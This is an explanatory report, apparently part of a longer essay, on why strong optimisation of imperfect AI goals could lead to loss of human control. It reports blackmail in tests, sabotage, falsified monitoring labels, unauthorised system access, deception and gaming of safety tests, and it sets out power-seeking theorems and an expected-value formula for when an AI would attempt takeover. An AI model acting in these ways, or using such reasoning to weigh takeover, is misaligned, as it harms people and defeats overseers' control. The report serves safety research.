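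In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. But trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can know the values of the character it is supposed to be without stating them as its own.

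Low scores can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

It is still uncertain how widely the benefits of such training spread. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update*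 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both findings could be correct. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests, so the agents could see whether a remedy worked, but nobody has a comparable test of character as a whole. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may see fewer passages like the one about blackmail, which would make checking harder.

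More capable models can still behave badly. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

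In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither company's agents had to be hostile to people, or ignorant of what people value, to act as they did. Training that rewards high scores could easily make a system seek information about how it is scored, even if it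 understands that its developers would object.

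## Why the goal matters more as optimisation gets stronger

Step 4 of the argument is that the choice of goal matters more as optimisation gets stronger. Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie has superpower, the ability to reshape the world efficiently by methods nobody expects, and literalness, which means it follows only precise rules, without the common sense people use to fill gaps in an instruction. A weak genie that was just as literal would only be a nuisance, like a golem that polishes a dish until it is paper-thin.

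Suppose an agent's goal is to satisfy people's desires. A weak agent could do this only by helping people get what they want, but a far stronger agent could also change what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm think it probably would, because people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's. If two candidates both want to win an election, no result will satisfy both, but rewiring their brains might. A superoptimizer could therefore satisfy desires more fully by altering everyone so that they are perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia. A weak agent with the same goal couldn't reach outcomes like this, where the goal differs from what people meant by it.

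Step 4 requires only that the goal a system pursues differ in some way from what people want. A system that learned its goals from human language might not be so literal, but a faulty scoring rule or a concept it learned slightly wrong could still cause such a difference.

### Goals that leave something out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that losing any one of several parts of human values would make the future worthless. A mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might replay one highly optimised experience for ever. Another mind might care about feeling that it had made a discovery or found love, but not about whether it really had. He did not think this was true of every part of our values. Most of his argument is in earlier posts, so the essay is better as a statement of the claim than as a defence of it.

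Value could be fragile in this way through four steps:

1. People give a system a goal that leaves out something they value, such as variety.
2. Variety competes with the goal for limited resources, such as time or space.
3. Whenever less variety would allow slightly more progress towards the goal, the system makes the trade, because losing variety costs it nothing.
4. A weak system soon runs out of trades that it can find, but a strong one continues until hardly any variety remains.

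Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this process. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and the system's goal mentions only some of them. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- People's utility changes smoothly, without jumps, and rises with every attribute. The system's goal does the same for the attributes it mentions.
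- More of any attribute uses up some of a shared budget.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The system pushes its score as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, true utility eventually falls to any given level, however bad, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result does not depend on the optimisation method or on which attributes the goal mentions.

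Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system gives up diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, for a total of 14.1. A weaker optimiser that stopped when all four were at 5 would have raised the total by 4 with the same incomplete goal.

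The budget assumption excludes valuable by-products of pursuing the goal. A reply to the forum essay *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Similarly, a service might keep its users happy because happy users bring in revenue. So not every omission from the goal is fatal. But a by-product is secure only while it remains part of the best way to reach the goal, and a stronger optimiser might find a way to make more money from compulsive users than from happy ones.

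### Choosing by an imperfect score

A goal can also cover everything people value but measure it with some error. Suppose each option's score is its true value *V* plus an independent error *X*, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Somebody picks the option with the highest score *u*. The expected true value of that option is

E[*V* | score = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

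The two variances are equal here, so on average half of the winning score is true value and half is error. The best of 1,000 scores averages 4.6, of which about 2.3 is true value. The best of a million averages 6.9, of which about 3.4 is true value. Stronger selection still gets better results, even though the error wastes some of the effort.

Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. For example, let the chance of an error greater than *x* be 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. The standard deviation of this error is 0.87, smaller than before. But the largest of a million such errors is usually more than 100, while the true values hardly ever exceed 5. The winner is therefore nearly always the option with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of an option picked at random.

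| Number of options | True value when choosing by true value | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

Even without error, the goal matters more with a million options than with a thousand. Someone who wanted the lowest true value would get −3.2 from a thousand options and −4.9 from a million, so the gap in true value between pursuing the right goal and pursuing its opposite grows from 6.5 to 9.7.

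Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail, the average true value of the options above a cut-off falls back to the average of all options as the cut-off rises. If the tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, the average rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues also examined two small reward models, programs that score text by how much people would probably like it. The scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models, but many real-world quantities, including financial returns, have heavy tails, and developers may train future systems on them.

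A light-tailed error is not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the score is exact for options whose true value is above 1 or below −1, but has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the mediocre options in between. The score is therefore right on average at every true value. Yet a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an excellent one, and however high the cut-off is, the average true value of the options above it never exceeds 1.

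In these examples, the worst result of strong selection on a bad score is an average option. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains why an average option could be a disaster in the real world. If nobody deploys the agent, the outcome is usually much better than a course of events unrelated to human preferences, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and evolution adapted them to those surroundings. Nobody chose the amount of oxygen in the air, for example, but people need it. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things slightly worse than if nobody had deployed it. In the paper's terms, an outcome is more catastrophic the closer it comes to a world unrelated to what people want. The average option is probably harmless if a person wrote the list, but it probably kills us if the list contains everything a superintelligence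 could do to the planet.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers often improve a language model by training it to get high scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

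They tried two methods. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

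reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α reflects how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. After the peak, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score.

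Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because true value would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words stop helping. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model.

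A rise and then a fall is only one possible result of more optimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement are also possible. For example, a score that is always exactly five points too high still ranks the options perfectly, so optimising for it does no harm, however strong the optimisation. *Optimizing the Score* also describes a recent case in which a change to a prompt raised a system's "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking the expected wording, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

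Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may make the results worse. Because of the logarithm, doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so someone who started with a thousand would need a trillion. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation. This supports step 4 directly, because a fixed amount of information about what people want can usefully guide only a limited amount of optimisation.

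These experiments concern the quality of a language model's answers, and a bad answer is not a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that writes software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts itself down. A very capable agent might therefore loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that its software still passed the tests, which would risk a huge blackout. An agent that acted at random would be safe, because it would almost never write code that anyone would accept.

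They prove that, under certain conditions, a goal is safe for a fully capable agent only if

information in the goal about what people want ≥ *D* / *p*

*D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, and *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the goal needs a million times *D*. The designer can't tell in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, so the goal must cover a vast number of them.

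The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but anyone who knows that people hate losing a hand can guess how they feel about losing a foot. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that the number of groups may still be far too large. But a language model can apply what it has learned about human values to many kinds of outcome at once, so the theorem doesn't show that training such a model to judge outcomes must fail. How accurately it would judge outcomes unlike any in its training is an empirical question.

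### Moral views that come apart

So far, this report has treated "what people want" as one thing, but people disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that stronger optimisation would make moral disagreements matter more. Hedonists think a life is good to the extent that it is pleasant, while others think it is good to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both groups favour curing diseases, because health helps people enjoy their lives and get what they want. Someone with limited power can therefore improve the world a great deal without deciding who is right.

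With much greater power, the easy improvements run out and the two views lead to different choices. For a hedonist, the best possible life might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which would be worth little on the other view. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap grows from about 17 centimetres to about 1.7 miles.

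An AI could therefore be friendly by one person's standards and not by another's, even if its makers gave it the goal they intended. But MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that nearly everything would be lost. Different groups might bargain, or build a system whose goal gives each moral view a share of the resources instead of pushing one view to its extreme. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent.

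### Soft optimisation

If strong optimisation of an imperfect goal is dangerous, one remedy is to optimise less. Soft optimisation means seeking a good enough outcome instead of the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a precise version. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a careful human might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can then be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any kind of harm,

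expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

The guarantee covers harms that nobody thought of, because it does not depend on what the harm is.

Suppose a careful manager is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One plan would be a disaster but has the highest score because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. The other plans are scored accurately. The manager chooses the disaster 0.1 per cent of the time, and a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 10 per cent picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the disaster 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a plan from roughly the best tenth. With *q* = 1 per cent, its plans are usually better, but the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent.

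Best-of-*n* has a similar property, since it can make any answer at most *n* times as likely as before. Developers who use reinforcement learning often try to keep the new model close to the old one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, but this gives weaker protection. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance under the old model and a 1 per cent chance under the new one, which is otherwise unchanged. The answer is now ten million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.15 nats, or 0.2 bits. A quantilizer with *q* = 10 per cent could make the same answer at most ten times as likely, which is a chance of one in a hundred million. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores have a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score in this way with almost no divergence from the original and no real improvement.

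Soft optimisation gives up some of what makes a superintelligence useful. If only one in a billion of the plans that people might choose would cure a disease, a quantilizer is unlikely to find a cure unless *q* is about one in a billion, and its guarantee then allows harms to become a billion times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe, and nobody has a list of safe actions for tasks that no human has ever done. Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a quantilizer with *q* = 10 per cent picks each of ten steps separately, a disastrous sequence can become ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. To avoid this, designers would have to apply the rule to whole plans, which is difficult when nobody can foresee each step.

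The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. If the score has a heavy-tailed error, the top tenth of actions may be little better than the rest. Marklund and colleagues have a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information about what people want, however small, some goal containing no more than that amount improves on doing nothing useful, provided that the optimisation is weak enough. But the improvement may be tiny, and the theorem does not specify how much optimisation is too much for a real system. Developers may also be tempted to optimise harder than is safe, because optimising harder does improve results up to a point.

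### When a small error is harmless

Some errors in a goal are harmless however strong the optimiser is. Suppose *T* is the true value of an outcome, *G* is the score the system gives it, and the two never differ by more than ε. Let *a* be the truly best outcome and *b* the one that the system picks. Then

*T*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*b*) − ε ≥ *G*(*a*) − ε ≥ *T*(*a*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the system picks the outcome with the highest score. A superintelligence with such a goal would lose at most 2ε compared with a perfect one. *On the fragility of values* uses a similar argument to conclude that values are fairly robust once somebody has fully spelled them out, and fragile only in how people first define them.

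However, the error must stay small for every outcome the system can reach. A goal that is accurate on average, or in every situation anyone has tested, may be badly wrong about an outcome nobody has imagined. A more capable system can reach more of these outcomes, so a goal that was good enough for a weaker system may not be good enough for its successor.

Overrating a bad outcome is much more dangerous than underrating a good one. If the score never overrates an outcome by more than ε, and is accurate to within ε for at least one good, achievable outcome, the system must choose something nearly as good as that outcome or better. Designers can therefore make a goal safer by lowering the scores of outcomes unlike those that people have judged. Aouad and colleagues note that such pessimistic adjustments can reduce the over-optimisation of reward models. However, a system with such a goal might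 reject a new kind of medicine because nobody had seen anything like it.

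## Whether the AI's goal would decide the outcome for humans

Step 5 of the argument is that nobody could stop a strong enough optimiser, so its goal would decide the outcome. A machine with a flawed goal might still leave people alone if controlling them didn't serve that goal, and people could correct it if it was too weak to resist. The step therefore needs reasons to expect machines both to seek control over people and to get it.

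### Why many goals might lead to the same means

The usual reason for expecting machines to seek control is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Their lists of these means include survival, resources, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. A machine that makes paperclips will make fewer if someone destroys it or changes its goal to making staples, and could make more if it had more steel. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of these means are forms of power, because each makes an agent better able to get what it wants.

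Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even without ill will towards people, the machine would take their resources because more computing power would raise its chance of success.

Bostrom argues that because such means would help many agents, many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Gallow might benefit from being a billionaire but doesn't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents could pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

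### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. To see how its theorem works, suppose a robot must either switch itself off for ever or enter a building with a red room and a blue room. Once inside, it can move between the rooms or stay in one, but it can't leave the building. A reward function assigns a number to each of the robot's three possible states (off, in the red room or in the blue room). The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest average reward in the long run.

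Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in *s* could collect, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. R(*s*) is the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction converts the total into an average per step, and the formula averages the result over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Being in either room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

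In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the arrangements made by shuffling the values of any one reward function. For example, a reward function might give 10 for being off, 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue room. These numbers can be arranged in six ways. Switching off is the best choice in two of them, and staying on is the best choice in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers. With ten rooms instead of two, switching off would be best in one arrangement in eleven.

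The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement makes switching off best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "red" produces one that makes staying on best. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so those that make switching off best cannot be the majority. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, with any rewards in place of the usual score. Under most reward functions, it is best not to die at once, because a dead player can reach only one final screen.

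These results concern optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, in a world with finitely many states that the agent can observe completely. Real training seldom produces optimal behaviour, and it may produce a system that pursues something other than its reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore considered many other ways of making decisions, some of them far from optimal, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the common condition as retargetability, which means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect a decision procedure towards different outcomes. Useful training methods often have this property. But the extended theorems still count settings, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce each one.

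Turner wrote in 2022 that unless AI research changed course, there was about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. By 2024 Turner was less pessimistic about the technical problem, and had come to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about it.

### What the theorem leaves open

An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people might fail to stop a machine that was already seeking control, and gives little reason to expect a machine to seek it.

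Thorstad also shows that the count of arrangements depends on how designers set up the problem. Suppose they replace the "off" state with eight harmless states, in each of which the robot counts a different flock of sheep. The robot can move freely among these states but can never leave them. There are now ten final places, and the best of them is one of the eight in 80 per cent of arrangements. By the theorem's standard, most reward functions would now lead the robot to count sheep for ever. If real agents would behave like this, designers could easily remove the danger by adding harmless states. If real agents would instead treat the eight states as much the same, counting states was never a good guide to their behaviour. The second possibility is more plausible, and it resembles the difficulty with default distributions, where the score depends on how an observer describes the alternatives.

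A count of rearranged values may also be little help in predicting what any actual agent will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would be a robber, but Thorstad was never likely to have those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of arrangements that make a crime the best choice, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

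This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but the outcome then depends on what values training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about those values. When asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the blackmail tests showed that a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

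Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model, from different stages of its training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts and used GPT-4o to classify whether the answers contained reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. The rate of such reasoning was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38 per cent after it had learned from comparisons between answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, the rate peaked early at 46 per cent and ended at 12 per cent.

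More reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase this kind of reasoning. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the average score on the judge's scale dropped only from 0.30 to 0.22. A second judge agreed with the first on about 69 per cent of answers overall but only 55 per cent at the peak. The test also covered only what the model wrote. Unlike the tested model, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a use for information about the scoring and a way to get it.

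### When power is worth seeking

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what rationality alone would lead it to do. For any two actions with different expected consequences, each is the better choice under infinitely many sets of desires. For example, a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

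Gallow finds that a random agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival, resources or power. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce a machine's later choices, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim about preserving desires and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

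Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can nearly always get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since an agent can ignore it.

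Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here with ten outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. If the agent likes every outcome except one, ruling that one out gives it a 100 per cent chance of something it likes, compared with 92 per cent if it raises the probability of an outcome it likes. If it likes only one outcome, raising that outcome's probability gives it a 25 per cent chance, compared with 11 per cent if it rules out one of the others.

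Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No other situation can be better for getting what an agent wants, whatever that is. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining it. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world where many agents hold power and seeking more is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants. So how far step 5 holds depends partly on whether any AI could have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

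### How an AI could gain a decisive lead

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a single AI must get far ahead of every rival, including other AI systems. It must turn that lead into control of physical assets, such as factories, weapons and power stations, before anyone catches up or intervenes. If it runs as many copies, they must also work together instead of competing. An AI could be much more intelligent than any person and still fail at any of these.

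The value of a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the amount of research that a developer's AI systems can do grows by a factor *g* each year. A developer that is *m* months ahead of an otherwise identical rival can do

*g*^(*m*/12)

times as much research. If *g* is 2, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems do as much research as people, their total research effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year. The estimate combines a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with 2.5 times as much computing power. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth a factor of five, and with thousandfold growth it would be worth about 32.

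A factor of five isn't obviously decisive. Large countries can't do whatever they like to small ones, even though they have many times as many scientists. The formula covers only the work of thinking, and the leader would also need time to run experiments and build factories. If its rise were slow, rivals and governments could use that time to respond.

A fast rise would also make human decisions worse. Forethought imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

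The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book who favoured strong prediction with weak steering expects that by the time people face a superintelligence, they will have defences built with AI that is smarter than any single human. The reviewer thinks an AI that gained god-like powers within days of reaching the human level could almost certainly conquer humanity, but one that took a decade to become clearly, but not dramatically, smarter than any person at every task probably could not. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument depends on a fast rise, but this comparison suggests that the argument is less plausible if the rise is slow.

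AI defences help only if the defending systems carry out their task. Systems built by the same developers with the same training methods as the attacker may share its faults. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack, so it isn't safe to assume that copies of a model would stop one another. The reviewer expects a close contest between attack and defence.

### Whether intelligence brings power

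Even a very intelligent AI might not become powerful, because much power comes from other people's cooperation. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him authority, not because his brain alone is the most effective optimisation engine on Earth.

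Yudkowsky's definition avoids the conclusion about Stalin because it divides what someone achieves by the resources they use, and Stalin had the resources of a whole state. But the definition also makes it harder to infer power from intelligence, since a mind could use resources extremely efficiently and still have very few of them. To become powerful, it would have to acquire resources from people who already have them.

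Patel's other main example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick had little power, but eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

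A commenter replied that an AI could be both an individual genius and a society, because thousands of nearly identical copies could share a goal and cooperate in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. This is a strong reply, because Trevithick's example suggests that large groups of capable minds do gain power. It leaves out the need to obtain authority over people, but an AI might gain that gradually by paying people for their work, or by making decisions so well that firms and governments came to rely on it. People could withdraw their cooperation at first, but doing so would harm them more as their reliance grew.

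Humans' position relative to other animals is the usual evidence that a large enough gap in ability brings power. Ernest Davis doubted this, noting that squirrels are faster than turtles and elephants have bigger brains than mice, but squirrels have no decisive strategic advantage over turtles, nor elephants over mice. MIRI replied that human intelligence and accumulated knowledge have given us such an advantage over chimpanzees, even though we are far from all-powerful. The gap between people and AI could also be much larger than the gaps Davis described. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI accepts that this speed would help less if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, which would also make the AI's progress easier for people to monitor.

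Much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that many generations built up and shared. A single unarmed person among many chimpanzees in a forest would not dominate them. Chimpanzees also didn't design us, test us before releasing us, or have machines to help them. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore good evidence that a large and lasting gap in collective ability leads to dominance, but weak evidence that a new AI would create such a gap before people could respond.

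### One AI or many

If several AI systems of similar strength existed, no single system's goal would decide the outcome. Each would have to bargain with the others or risk a fight. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people in them.

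Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. People compete for power when they want different things and none will give way.

A balance of power between AI systems would not automatically benefit humans. The systems might make agreements that ignored people, just as rival empires have divided up territory without consulting the inhabitants. People would do better if at least some of the systems cared about them, or if people still controlled something the systems needed.

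People could also lose control without a takeover. Turner describes a future in which thousands of narrow systems compete for people's money and attention as intensely as social media does now. None of them plans to rule the world, but people find them difficult or impossible to get rid of. The outcome would then depend on many systems' goals and on the competition among them. Making one system friendly would matter less than step 5 implies, and the rules of that competition would matter more.

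### Between friendly and unfriendly

Will MacAskill objects that "misalignment" covers two very different things, though step 5 is often put as a choice between a friendly superintelligence and a fatal one. An imperfectly aligned AI doesn't always try to do what its developer or user intended, while a catastrophically misaligned AI tries hard to disempower all of humanity whenever it has the opportunity. Thorstad gives a mild example of the first, an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. A small error doesn't always give an AI a reason to take over, although the fragility of value suggests that it can have large effects under strong optimisation.

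Whether it does depends on what the AI could get without a takeover. Let *C* be the value to the AI of cooperating with people, *T* the value of a successful takeover and *F* the value of a failed one. If a takeover would succeed with probability *p*, attempting it is the better choice only when

*p* · *T* + (1 − *p*) · *F* > *C*

Suppose *T* is 1 and *F* is 0. An AI that gets 0.9 by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it gets 0.1 by cooperating, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

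An AI indifferent to people might therefore behave well while a takeover was likely to fail. As it became stronger, *p* would approach 1 and the restraint would disappear. A partly friendly AI could be safer. Suppose it cared enough about people that disempowering them reduced *T* from 1 to 0.8. If it got 0.9 by cooperating, it would have no reason to take over even if success were certain. If it got only 0.1, a takeover would still be better for it. Modest concern for people may be enough for an AI whose other wants are easy to satisfy, but not for one that always wants more of something, such as energy or matter.

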